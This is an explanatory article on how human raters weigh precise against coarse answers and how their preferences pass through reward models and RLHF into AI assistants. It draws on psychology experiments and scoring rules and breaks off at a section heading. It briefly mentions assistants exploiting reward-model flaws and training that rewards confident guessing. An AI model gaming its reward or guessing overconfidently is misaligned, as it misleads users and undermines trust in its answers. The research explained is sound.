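# How human raters trade precision against accuracy in preference data

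## What are precision and accuracy in an answer, and how do human labels train an assistant?

An answer's accuracy is how close it is to the truth, and its precision is how specific it is. Someone with incomplete knowledge usually has to trade one for the other, because a more specific claim can be false in more ways. The same trade-off arises in building AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them partly on human raters' judgments about which of two answers is better, and the raters often have to choose between a more precise answer and one that is more likely to be right.

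Take the question "When was Mark Bils born?" Bils is an American economist whose date of birth is 1 December 1958. An assistant could reply in any of four ways:

| Reply | Grain size | Expresses doubt? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "22 March 1958" | day | no | no |
| "1958" | year | no | yes |
| "I think it was 1 December 1958" | day | yes | yes |
| "I don't know" | none | makes no claim to doubt | makes no claim |

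The wrong date is an actual reply from ChatGPT 3.5. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked it the question in December 2023, as they report in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, a paper on matching an answer's level of detail to what a model knows. The replies included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. Each has the wrong day but the right year, so the model could apparently have answered correctly by giving only the year.

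### Grain size, hedging and abstention

Grain size is how finely an answer specifies its content. A date given to the day is finer-grained, or more precise, than one given only to the year or century. A coarse answer gives less detail than the questioner asked for, or than the speaker could have given, without expressing doubt. Grain size applies to places and people as well as dates. For example, "the Barbican Centre", "London" and "the UK" are all correct answers to the question of where the Guildhall School of Music and Drama has its headquarters.

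Informativeness is how far an answer narrows down the possibilities, whether or not it is true. If an event happened in the twentieth century, it has about 36,500 possible dates. The answer "1958" leaves 365 of them, and a full date leaves one. A wrong date narrows the possibilities as much as the right one, so it can still make a reader feel well informed.

Yona and colleagues use the word a little differently, because they want a test score. They list the correct answers from finest to coarsest, find the finest level $i$ that a reply matches, and give the reply $e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$ points. A reply that matches no correct answer gets zero, however exact it is. If the levels for Bils are day, month and year, then "1958" matches at the third level and gets $e^{-2\lambda}$. Someone has to judge how fast an answer should lose value as it gets coarser, and set $\lambda$ accordingly. With $\lambda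 = 0.1$ the bare year is worth 0.82 of the full date, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ only 0.37.

A hedge is a phrase such as "I think" or "perhaps" that expresses doubt about a claim without changing its grain size. "I think it was 1 December 1958" is as precise as the same date stated flatly, but it adds a warning about how far to rely on the date. The coarse answer "1958" carries no such warning and, being true, needs none. Speakers can hedge and give a coarse answer at the same time ("probably 1958"), but the two are independent, and a rater who dislikes "I think" may not object to "1958". Evidence that raters mark down hedges therefore does not show that they mark down coarse answers.

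Abstention is declining to answer. Unlike a coarse answer, it tells the reader nothing about Bils, not even the decade. Tests of factual knowledge often allow for abstention but not for coarse answers. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, describes on its Transparency Hub a test with questions on 41 subjects in which graders mark each answer as right, wrong or declined. The description has no separate mark for a correct answer that is coarser than required, so "1958" would have to go under one of the three. Such tests can still show a good deal about how willing a model is to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and as a result gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Counts of right, wrong and declined answers cannot show whether any of the incorrect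 ones would have been correct if they had been coarser.

An answer can become longer and make more claims without becoming more precise. If an assistant says that Bils was born in 1958 and then adds two sentences about his career, the birth date is no more precise than before. In ordinary data, responses differ in several ways at once. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, takes its running example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on the responses of many models. The question is whether the assistant knows who the South African president is. One response consists of the name Jacob Zuma. The other, which the rater preferred, opens with the date of the model's last update, names Cyril Ramaphosa, and closes with advice to check a recent source. The two responses are equally precise, since each names one person, but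 the preferred one is several times longer and hedges. We can't tell from this label alone whether the rater was rewarding the correct name, the caution or the fuller reply.

Counting over many such pairs does not solve the problem, because the features still occur together. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about simple correlations and uses paired rewrites instead. A language model rewrites a response to exaggerate one feature, such as length or jargon, and then rewrites the result to undo the exaggeration. Both members of the pair have then passed through the model and differ mainly in the chosen feature. One of the features is vagueness, which is broader than coarseness. The paper's vague response to a question about the benefits of exercise says that it helps with weight, supports health and improves well-being, where the original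 explained that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes. The vague version is coarser, but it also makes more claims and explains less. A clean test of grain size would compare "1958" with "1 December 1958" and change nothing else.

### From a rater's choice to an assistant's behaviour

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook with the same title as the survey, traces the standard training method to InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2022. Developers start with a base model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word and continues whatever text it receives. They first train it on sample questions and answers until it responds like an assistant. Next, they collect human comparisons and train a second model to predict them. Finally, they train the assistant further, using the second model to score its responses.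 The last two steps make up reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Developers train assistants on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the one the rater chose. They ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Some rating interfaces let the rater mark how strong the preference is on a five- or eight-point scale, but according to Lambert, developers still commonly reduce the rating to a plain choice before training. The label is then the same whether the rater slightly preferred the exact date or thought "1958" was a useless reply. Lambert also warns that the chosen response is often not correct, only better than the other one. A rater who has to choose between "22 March 1958" and "19 May 1958" produces a label that can be used for training whichever date they pick.

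From the pairs, developers train a reward model, which gives any response a score that predicts raters' choices. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

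$x$ is the prompt, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses. $\succ$ means "preferred to", so the left-hand side is the probability that a rater shown $x$ chooses response 1. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two rewards, $z$, into a probability, and $e$ is the constant 2.718. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if response 1 scores one point higher and to 88% if it scores two points higher.

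Developers train the reward model by adjusting it until the formula makes the raters' choices as probable as possible. They do this by maximising the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Suppose that 70% of raters preferred the wrong date, "22 March 1958", to "1958". The best-fitting rewards would then put the wrong date ahead by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 points. Whether a response is true affects its reward only so far as raters noticed. Since only the difference between rewards counts, adding ten points to both responses would change nothing, so a high score does not mean that a response is good in absolute terms.

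A reward model can confuse precision with length. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, and fitting it is a logistic regression on the differences in those features between the two responses. If the more precise answer in every training pair is also longer by a proportional amount, a large weight on precision and none on length fits the labels exactly as well as the reverse. But the two resulting models would score a short, precise answer differently.

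In the last step the assistant writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the assistant towards the kinds of response that score well. Developers do not let it chase the score without limit. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where the first term is the average reward of the assistant's responses, $\pi$ is the assistant (strictly, the probabilities it gives to possible responses), $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this step, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the one has drifted from the other. The number $\tau$ sets the price of drifting. Without the penalty an assistant can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model instead of getting better.

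The solution to the problem multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model used to give "22 March 1958" and "1958" equally often, and the reward gap is the 0.85 from above. The odds in favour of the wrong date become $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\tau}$. At $\tau = 1$ the assistant picks the wrong date over the year 70% of the time, as the raters did. This rises to 84% at $\tau = 0.5$ and above 99.9% at $\tau = 0.1$. Real training only approximates this solution, but it can still turn a moderate preference among raters into a nearly fixed habit in the assistant, even if the reward model has copied the preference without error.

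The question about coarse answers therefore has two parts. The first is whether raters over-reward or under-reward coarse answers, meaning that they favour them more, or less, than a stated standard of answer quality warrants. The standard is necessary because a 70% vote for exact dates is not a bias if the dates are nearly always right and the reader needs the day. The second is whether any such bias carries over into the reward model and then into the assistant. Evidence on the first part does not settle the second, because the bias might fade if the reward model fails to pick out grain size among everything else that varies between responses, or it might grow, as in the example just given.

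### Human labels in 2026

In 2022 the three-step recipe made up nearly all of post-training, the work that turns a base model into an assistant. Lambert, in the version of his book dated 29 November 2026, describes RLHF as one part of post-training among several. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs, then a short run of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek R1, from 2025, relied mainly on that kind of reinforcement learning and used preference-based reward models in its final stage to refine the result. Many developers now train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one model.

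*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three current sources of reward: human feedback, verifiable rewards, and rubric-based rewards. Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with the known solution to a math problem or running tests on code. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. An AI judge (a language model that scores or compares responses in place of a human rater) marks a response on each criterion, and the reward combines these marks. AI judges can also label ordinary preference pairs.

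None of these removes the choice between precision and accuracy. A program can check a birth date against a reference, but whoever writes it must first decide how much credit to give an answer with only the correct year, such as "1958". If only an exact match counts, that answer scores the same as a wrong date, so training favors guessing a full date. The paper makes the general point that being able to verify an answer does not determine what to reward, or by how much. With a rubric, the decision falls to the writer of the criteria and the judge that applies them.

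Leading companies still use human labels. Anthropic says in its September 2026 system card that it engages workers through data platforms to help improve its models, and lists "preference selection" among their tasks. Google DeepMind lists human-preference data among the post-training material in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He puts a smaller contract for human data at around $500,000. Because of the expense, many teams that are new to the work use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead. He knows of no open model whose makers have released all of its human preference data and their methods for collecting it. Outsiders who want to know how raters treat a coarse answer therefore have to rely on experiments and public datasets, the largest recent example being NVIDIA's HelpSteer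 series.

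## How do people weigh precision against accuracy?

The psychologist Ilan Yaniv and the statistician Dean Foster began to study this trade-off around 1990. Their studies, and later ones at the University of Haifa, used questions about quantities, such as dates, distances and populations. For a quantity, an experimenter can measure grain size as the width of the range an answer covers, so "1958" is one year wide and "the 1950s" is ten. Some participants were given estimates and said which they preferred, much as raters do. Others made their own estimates and decided how precise to be.

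### People who receive estimates

*Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990) starts with an everyday case. John promises to be at a meeting at 5:00, and Bill promises to be there "fivish". Both arrive at 5:15, but John's lateness seems worse because he committed to a more exact time. People seem to judge an error relative to the precision the speaker claimed.

But listeners also want to learn something, and "fivish" is less help in planning a meeting. To see how people balance accuracy against precision, Yaniv and Foster asked participants to imagine being a senator who gets quick estimates from two aides and later compares them with the truth. One question was how much the US federal government spent on education in 1987. Aide A answered $20 to 40 billion and aide B $18 to 20 billion. The correct figure was $22.5 billion, so only A's range contained it. Participants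 said which aide they would rather consult in future. A model that combined the size of the error with the width of the range predicted their preferences.

*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three further studies in which participants ranked estimates in order of preference. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes an item from the third study, which asked how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants saw two estimates, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the correct answer was 159. When asked which estimate was better, 90% chose "140–150", although only "50–300" contains 159.

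These participants preferred the narrow range even though they had the correct number in front of them and could see that the range did not include it. A rater who cannot check an answer might believe the narrow range is right. Whether the participants' preference was a mistake depends on what the estimate is for.

However, the narrow range also has a slightly more accurate midpoint. The middle of "140–150" is 145, which is 14 below the truth, and the middle of "50–300" is 175, which is 16 above it. The same is true of the senator's aides, where the middle of B's range is $3.5 billion off and the middle of A's is $7.5 billion off. A participant who ignored width and chose the range with the closer midpoint would pick the narrow one both times. The 90% figure is therefore evidence that people will forgive an estimate for missing the truth, but we can't use it alone to judge how much they value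 a narrow range. The whole pattern of rankings in the 1995 studies is better evidence, and it supported a model that adds accuracy and informativeness together.

### A formula for the trade-off

The model gives each estimate a penalty with two parts. For a range with midpoint $m$ and width $g$, and a true value $t$, the penalty is

$$L = \frac{|t-m|}{g} + w \ln g$$

and people should prefer the estimate with the lower penalty. The first part is the error measured in widths of the range itself. For example, "120–140" and "130–132" are about equally far from 159, with midpoints 29 and 28 below it. But the error is about one and a half widths for the first range and 14 widths for the second, so the second looks much worse, like John's promise to come at 5:00.

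The second part is the penalty for vagueness. It uses the natural logarithm of the range's width, so doubling a range adds the same penalty whether it grows from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2002), use the same measure and trace it to Fechner's law in the psychology of perception, under which people respond less to each further increase in a quantity. The weight $w$ is how much a person cares about informativeness compared with accuracy.

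In the United Nations item, the penalty for "140–150" is $14/10 + w \ln 10$, and the penalty for "50–300" is $16/250 + w \ln 250$. The narrow estimate wins if

$$w > \frac{1.4 - 0.064}{\ln 250 - \ln 10} = \frac{1.336}{3.219} \approx 0.42$$

The same calculation for the two aides gives a threshold of 0.60. Someone with a weight of 0.5 would therefore choose the narrow range for the United Nations and the wide one for education spending.

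The formula also implies an ideal width. For a given midpoint, the penalty is lowest when $g = |t-m|/w$, where the error is $w$ times the width. A range contains the truth only if the error is at most half its width, so for anyone whose weight is above 0.5, the ideal range is too narrow to contain the truth. With a midpoint of 145 and a weight of 1, for instance, the best range for the United Nations is 138 to 152, which stops seven short of the correct answer. If listeners really judge this way, a speaker who wants to please them should make the range about as wide as the error he expects, rather than wide enough to be right nearly every time.

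### People who give estimates

In 1997 Yaniv and Foster tested how precise people make their own estimates. They gave three groups different instructions and the same 42 general-knowledge questions, on subjects such as the height of Mount Everest and the date of the first transatlantic flight.

| Instructions | People | Ranges that contained the truth | Typical error, in widths | Widening needed for 95% |
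|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark a range on a scale of your choice, as if answering a friend | 44 | 55% | 0.70 | 9 times |
| Give a range that you are 95% sure contains the answer | 43 | 43% | 1.08 | 17 times |
| Give a best guess and a plus-or-minus error | 44 | 45% | 0.71 | 15 times |

The people answering a friend saw four to six scales for each question. The coarsest had a single interval covering every possible answer, and the others divided that range more and more finely. For a date, they could mark a century or a decade, or write the exact year. Their hit rate was 55%, but it falls to 46% excluding the coarsest scale, which could not be wrong. The 1990 paper also gives 46%, apparently from the same survey of 44 University of Chicago students, so the two papers should not count as separate evidence on this point.

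People asked for ranges they were 95% certain of did not give significantly wider ranges than the other groups, and more than half of their ranges missed the correct answer. To reach 95%, the median person would have had to make every range 17 times as wide, and even the best performer would have needed ranges five times as wide. If someone put the US population at 200 to 260 million, a range five times as wide would run from 80 to 380 million, and one 17 times as wide would run from below zero to 740 million. When the researchers demonstrated the task in class, students often objected that such wide ranges would be worthless.

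The ranges still indicated how much people knew. The wider a person's range, the larger the error tended to be, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. Among those answering a friend, only 1.8% of answers were off by more than ten times the width of the range. People also chose sensibly how precise to be. If they had given an exact figure for every question, 5% would have been right, but 56% of the exact figures they chose to give were right. Yaniv and Foster conclude that listeners should take a range as a forecast of the likely error, not as limits that almost certainly contain the truth.

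This behaviour would roughly suit listeners who judge by the formula. If speakers were aiming to please them, the typical errors in the table would put $w$ between 0.7 and 1.1, high enough that these listeners would prefer the narrow estimate for both the United Nations and education spending. This range is approximate because it is based on medians, and a few very large errors would raise the averages.

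A simpler explanation is that people thought their narrow ranges were safe. Ackerman and Goldsmith, in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2008), point out that overconfidence could account for some of the misses and that the 1997 studies had no direct evidence that people were reluctant to be vague. The group that had to be 95% sure did not rate the ranges it gave, so we can't tell whether people misjudged their chances or knowingly took a risk.

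Yaniv and Foster find some support in a 1993 study by Bar-Hillel and Neter, who asked people to predict a person's group from a description. Participants often named a narrow group, such as the physics department, over the broader one containing it, such as the natural sciences. The broader group was necessarily the safer prediction, and in one of the studies it also had the higher expected payoff. Yaniv and Foster take this to show that people find it hard to resist being informative. But Bar-Hillel and Neter, in their title, call the result a fallacy in judging probability. If a description that sounds like a physicist makes "physics" seem more likely than "natural sciences", participants may have believed they were choosing the safer answer.

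### Choosing between a coarse and a precise answer

To make it easier to see what people give up for precision, Goldsmith and colleagues had students at the University of Haifa answer 40 questions at two set grain sizes. For example, the students had to give both a two-year range and a ten-year range for the fall of the Berlin Wall. On average, the coarse ranges were five times as wide as the precise ones. The students then went back and chose one of their two answers to each question. In the first two experiments they imagined they were expert witnesses before a government committee, and in the third they could win money.

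| Experiment | Precise answers correct | Coarse answers correct | Questions on which people chose the precise answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: expert witness | 32% | 75% | 41% |
| 2: expert witness, with confidence ratings | 28% | 65% | 30% |
| 3: cash rewards, with confidence ratings | 24% | 62% | 24% |

In all three experiments, people gave a mix of precise and coarse answers, and they chose between them with some skill. In the first experiment, the precise answers they gave were right 50% of the time. When they gave a coarse answer instead, the precise one would have been right only 21% of the time.

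Even so, only half of the precise answers that these imaginary experts gave the committee were right, compared with 88% of the coarse versions they had already written down. They gave up 38 percentage points of accuracy for ranges that were typically about a fifth as wide.

Part of the reason is that they overrated their precise answers. In the second experiment, people thought on average that a precise answer had a 45% chance of being right, when the true figure was 28%. Their estimates for coarse answers were closer, averaging 71% when the true figure was 65%. When someone felt equally sure of a precise answer and a coarse one, the coarse one was about 26 percentage points more likely to be right. A person could therefore use a sensible rule to choose between the two and still give too many precise answers.

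Goldsmith and colleagues compared two rules for choosing between a precise answer and a coarse one. Under the simpler rule, people give the precise answer if they think its chance of being right meets a minimum they have set, called a confidence criterion, and the coarse answer otherwise. Under the more demanding rule, they work out what each answer is worth, allowing for the chance that it is wrong, and choose the better one. In the second experiment, confidence in the precise answer was the best single predictor of people's choices. Greater confidence in the coarse answer made people slightly more inclined to give the precise one, whereas it should have made them more inclined to give the coarse one if they were weighing the two against each other.

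In the third experiment, a correct precise answer earned 5 Israeli shekels on half of the questions and 2 on the rest. A correct coarse answer always earned 1, and a wrong answer always lost 1. Let $p$ be the chance that the precise answer is right and $q$ the chance that the coarse one is. On the 5-shekel questions, the precise answer is worth $5p - (1-p) = 6p - 1$ shekels on average, and the coarse answer is worth $2q - 1$. The precise answer is therefore worth more whenever $p$ is more than a third of $q$. On the 2-shekel questions, $p$ has to be more than two thirds of $q$.

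The students knew the cash rewards in advance and responded to them, but by their own estimates they still gave coarse answers too often. They gave precise answers to 29% of the better-paid questions and 19% of the others. On average, they thought a precise answer had a 35% chance of being right and a coarse one 60%. With those chances, a precise answer to a better-paid question is worth 1.1 shekels on average and a coarse one 0.2, yet they gave coarse answers to 71% of these questions. They may have disliked the risk of losing a shekel.

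The confidence criterion described people's behaviour better than any weighing of payoffs. Goldsmith and colleagues estimated that people required about 74% confidence before they gave a precise answer when the reward was smaller, and 58% when it was larger. This rule predicted about 90% of their choices, compared with 76% for the rule that compared the two answers.

### When no answer is both likely and informative

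With only a confidence criterion, someone who knew very little and could choose any range would have to keep widening it until it was likely enough to be right, however silly it sounded. Ackerman and Goldsmith give the example of a person who has no idea when Disney's *Snow White* came out and has to say "sometime between 1880 and 1970". They suggest that people also have an informativeness criterion, a limit on how coarse an answer can be and still count as a reasonable reply. People who know enough can find a range that meets both criteria, but otherwise they have to violate one of them.

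How coarse an answer people will accept depends on the question. Before the experiments, three student judges sorted possible answers into reasonably informative and unacceptably coarse. They accepted "1920–1950" for the year Franklin Roosevelt was first elected president, but found the equally wide "1900–1930" too coarse for the year David Ben-Gurion immigrated to what is now Israel. The judges were Israeli, and Israeli high schools teach the life of Ben-Gurion, the country's first prime minister.

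In the main experiment, 24 students answered 40 questions with ranges of any width, trying to be as helpful as possible to a friend. Half of the questions were moderately hard. The other half were so hard that most people could be right only by giving a range that the judges had found unacceptable. The students could have been equally accurate on both sets by widening their ranges, but they were right on 63% of the moderately hard questions and 37% of the very hard ones.

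The students' confidence ratings help separate a reluctance to be vague from overconfidence. Their average confidence was 71% on the moderately hard questions and 60% on the very hard ones, so they were aware of 11 points of the 26-point difference in accuracy and gave the narrower ranges anyway. They did not notice the other 15 points because they were more overconfident on the very hard questions. Both explanations for narrow ranges therefore seem right, and overconfidence accounts for more of this difference.

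The researchers also estimated each student's confidence criterion, which averaged about 70%. On the very hard questions, 45% of answers fell below the student's own criterion, compared with 27% on the moderately hard ones. Another way of estimating the criterion gave higher figures, 56% and 35%, but a similar gap. To check that the gap came from a lack of knowledge and not from something else about the questions, they ran a second experiment using only very hard questions. The students first read short texts that contained the answers to half of them. Their answers fell below their criterion on 25% of the questions whose answers they had read and 45% of the rest.

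Ackerman and Goldsmith tested whether asking for confidence ratings led people to give narrower ranges, since a person who can add "but I'm not so sure" may feel free to be more precise. They repeated the main experiment without asking for ratings while people chose their ranges. The new participants gave answers of about the same width and accuracy, so the chance to express doubt does not explain why the ranges were so narrow. The experiment did not test whether a hedge makes a listener more forgiving.

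In the last experiment, students could also answer "don't know". They did so for 45% of the very hard questions and 30% of the moderately hard ones, even though they could have given a range of any width. They seem to have preferred admitting ignorance to giving a true but nearly uninformative answer. The share of answers below their confidence criterion fell from about 35% to 17%, most sharply on the very hard questions.

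Students who could say "don't know" were more confident in the answers they still gave, but those answers were hardly more accurate. On the very hard questions, average confidence rose from 60% to 69%, while accuracy rose from 37% to 39%. For every 100 such questions, students without the option gave about 37 right answers and 63 wrong ones. Those with it gave about 21 right answers and 34 wrong ones, and said "don't know" to the remaining 45. Abstention therefore removed almost half of both the wrong and the right answers.

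Even when people could abstain, some of their answers fell below the criterion. Ackerman and Goldsmith think that measurement error accounts for part of this, but they suspect that people also don't like to say "don't know" too often. They caution that the experiments cannot show that people were more reluctant to be vague than to be wrong. People clearly gave answers in which they had too little confidence, but they may also have exceeded their limit on coarseness, as a compromise.

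### Conversational norms and the timing of rewards

Both research groups explain the reluctance to be vague by citing the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate. This includes being truthful and giving as much information as the situation requires, but no more. The range "50–300" is true but gives much less information than a person asking about the United Nations could reasonably want, while someone who offers the false range "140–150" in good faith is at least trying to help. This may be why the wider range can seem worse even after people learn the correct answer.

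Listeners can also take a precise answer as a sign that the speaker knows, if they assume that a cooperative speaker is no more precise than he has reason to be. Zhang and Schwarz (2012) told consumers when a project was due to finish and asked for the earliest and latest dates it might actually finish. The consumers gave a narrower range when the announcement expressed the same length of time in finer units.

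Grice's norm also limits precision, since speakers should not give more detail than the listener needs. It better explains why people reject a range of 250 countries than why they would want a birth date to the day. The experiments on speakers support the norm only indirectly, because participants imagined a friend or a committee as their listener and nobody reacted to their answers.

Yaniv and Foster also argue that a listener can tell how informative an answer is as soon as he hears it, but can tell whether it is accurate only later, when the truth becomes known. The speaker therefore gets credit for precision immediately and is blamed for mistakes only later. Ackerman and Goldsmith add that the listener may never learn the truth, and that research on other kinds of decisions has found that people give less weight to future consequences. A speaker who wants to make a good impression thus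 has reason to be more precise than his knowledge allows.

None of these experiments varied the delay, so the argument is plausible but untested here. It also cannot account for the United Nations item, because participants already knew the answer when they chose. If the argument is right, listeners who do not know the truth should favour narrow ranges even more often than those participants, 90% of whom chose the narrow range.

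### Later findings

Who makes the error seems to matter. Nakamura (2010), in *Wrong prediction by experts provide more support than that by novices*, reports that a wrong prediction provides more support when it comes from an expert. Yaniv and Foster's formula has no term for the speaker, so it gives the same range the same score whoever states it.

*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) poses a more serious challenge. Participants were shown how likely various outcomes were and asked to make predictions. They tended to pick the prediction most likely to be exactly right, even when another would have been closer on average. *People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds*, a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, adds that satisfaction fell sharply between a perfect prediction and a slightly wrong one, but much larger errors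 lowered it only a little further.

This does not fit a formula in which the penalty for error grows steadily from zero. Adding a fixed penalty $c$ for any estimate that misses the truth could fix the formula. In the United Nations item, people would then prefer the narrow range only if $w$ were above $(1.336 + c)/3.219$, which is 0.73 for $c = 1$. Most people in that study chose the narrow range, so the fixed penalty cannot have been very large compared with the value they placed on precision.

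The two findings may also concern different things. Dietvorst's participants predicted single outcomes, where being exactly right was an achievement. In Yaniv and Foster's study, "50–300" was right only because it covered almost every plausible number. People may care a good deal about being right and still give little credit for an answer that could hardly have been wrong. If so, how they rate a coarse answer depends largely on whether they see it as a real answer or an evasion.

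### From quantities to chat answers

Unlike "50–300", "1958" is a normal way to answer the question, which was when Mark Bils was born, and it would have been easy to get wrong. The formula also treats the two answers very differently. ChatGPT's wrong date, 22 March 1958, is one day wide and 254 days from the truth, so the first part of its penalty is 254. "1958" is 365 days wide and its midpoint is 152 days from the truth, so its penalty is $0.42 + 5.9w$. The wrong date would have the lower penalty only if $w$ were above 43, about a hundred times the threshold in the United Nations item. Even 15 August, the closest of ChatGPT's three wrong dates, would need a $w$ of 18.

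If the formula applies to such answers, raters who know Bils's birthday should nearly all prefer the year to the wrong day. But if one response says "1957", which is off by one year, and the other says "the 1950s", the more precise answer wins at any weight above 0.28. Its error is the same size as its grain, one year. Raters who know the truth should accept a precise answer that is off by about one unit of its own grain size, but not one that is off by hundreds of units.

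This applies the formula far outside the numerical ranges in Yaniv and Foster's examples. Most people wouldn't count the days between March and December, and they may see a wrong day in the right year as nearly correct. Dietvorst's results suggest the opposite, since his participants lost most of their satisfaction as soon as a prediction was slightly wrong. This could be tested directly by asking people who know the answer to choose between a wrong date and the right year.

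Ackerman and Goldsmith list several ways their experiments differ from ordinary conversation. Their participants had to answer with numbers, and the exchange ended with the answer. In a chat, a user who gets "1958" and needs the exact date can ask for it, so a coarse answer may delay him by only a few seconds. A rater who compares two finished responses sees the coarse answer but not the follow-up that could have completed it. Ackerman and Goldsmith also cite Weber and Brewer's (2008) eyewitness study, which extends the findings from numbers to verbal categories. These make up more of what people ask assistants about than numbers do.

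The participants also answered a somewhat different question from the one raters face. Yaniv and Foster's senators said which aide they would rather consult in future. A narrow miss can be a good reason to trust an aide next time, because it suggests that he roughly knows the answer. A rater usually has to say which response is better, and a user who asked for a date of birth has to rely on the answer in that response.

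Finally, each estimate in these experiments was a single range, whereas chat responses usually differ in several ways at once. Someone who would choose "1958" over a wrong date when shown only the two dates may not notice the difference in the middle of a biography.

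## When is a coarse answer better than a precise one?

Nine in ten of Yaniv and Foster's participants preferred "140–150" to "50–300" as an estimate of the number of United Nations members, which was 159. Whether they over-rewarded precision depends on how we judge which estimate was better. We could use at least four standards, which often rank answers differently: the probability that the answer is true, a statistical score that combines width and error, a score that gives partial credit for coarser answers, and the value of the answer to someone who has to act on it.

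Probability is the simplest candidate standard, but it isn't enough on its own. A coarse answer that includes the precise one is always at least as likely to be true, since anyone born on 1 December 1958 was born in 1958. If raters judged by probability alone, they should never prefer the exact date, and the vaguest reply to any question would be the best. *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021), a philosophical paper on how people answer when they are unsure, gives the example of someone who is asked where a student will go to law school and replies "Somewhere". That reply is certain to be true but doesn't help. A usable standard has to give some credit for precision, and the other three candidates differ in how much they give.

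### The interval score

Statisticians often score a numerical range with the interval score, also called the Winkler score. For a range from $l$ to $u$, it is

$$S_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,d$$

where $d$ is the distance by which the range misses the true value, or zero if the range contains it. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) describes this as the sum of two penalties, one for width and one for missing the truth, so lower scores are better. The number $\alpha$ is the share of misses that the range is meant to allow. It is 0.1 for a 90% range and 0.05 for a 95% range.

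In the United Nations item, "140–150" is 10 wide and misses 159 by 9, while "50–300" is 250 wide and does not miss.

| Level | Score of "140–150" | Score of "50–300" | Better estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 + 10 × 9 = 100 | 250 | narrow |
| 90% | 10 + 20 × 9 = 190 | 250 | narrow |
| 95% | 10 + 40 × 9 = 370 | 250 | wide |
| 99% | 10 + 200 × 9 = 1,810 | 250 | wide |

The two estimates score equally if the ranges are supposed to be right 92.5% of the time. The participants' choice was sound if the intended level was 90%, and a mistake if it was 95%. The item, as Yaniv and Foster describe it, specifies no level, so the score alone cannot show that the participants chose wrongly.

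The factor $2/\alpha$ rewards honest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster considers raising the top of her range by one unit. The extra width adds one point to her score, but the change subtracts about $2/\alpha$ points if the truth lies above the range. Raising the top therefore lowers her average score as long as she thinks the chance of that is more than $\alpha/2$. For a 90% range, she should stop when there is a 5% chance left above the range and, by the same reasoning, a 5% chance below it. To get the lowest average score, she has to report the 90% range she believes in. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

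With a midpoint of 145 and a weight of 1, Yaniv and Foster's formula favours the range 138 to 152, which misses the truth. By the interval score, the best range with that midpoint is 131 to 159, which just reaches the truth, and this holds at every confidence level. The formula treats a range as a forecast of the likely error, while the interval score treats it as a range that should contain the answer.

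In a later essay, Dorst and Mandelkern argue that people give narrow ranges because they take a request for a range as a request for a guess. They cite a study in which people gave ten ranges, each supposed to have a 90% chance of containing the right answer, and then estimated that only about six of the ten did. A reader objected that someone who understands the task, is paid to do it well and still gives narrow ranges is being irrational. Dorst replied that most studies don't pay for the right thing, and that doing so may be hard. If people earn money for getting exactly nine out of ten ranges right, they can give nine infinitely wide ranges and one that is sure to be wrong. Experimenters could prevent this by basing payment on the interval score, which gives an infinitely wide range an infinite penalty.

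Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) used the score to show that language models' ranges were too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, they asked small models of the time, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to estimate quantities such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The models gave ranges in powers of ten. Ranges that should have contained the truth 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time, and asking for more certainty hardly changed how often they were right. The researchers then widened the ranges by an amount they had worked out on other questions. These coarser answers improved the average score by 25% for ranges meant to be right 90% of the time, and by 59% for those meant to be right 99% of the time.

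### Partial credit for coarser answers

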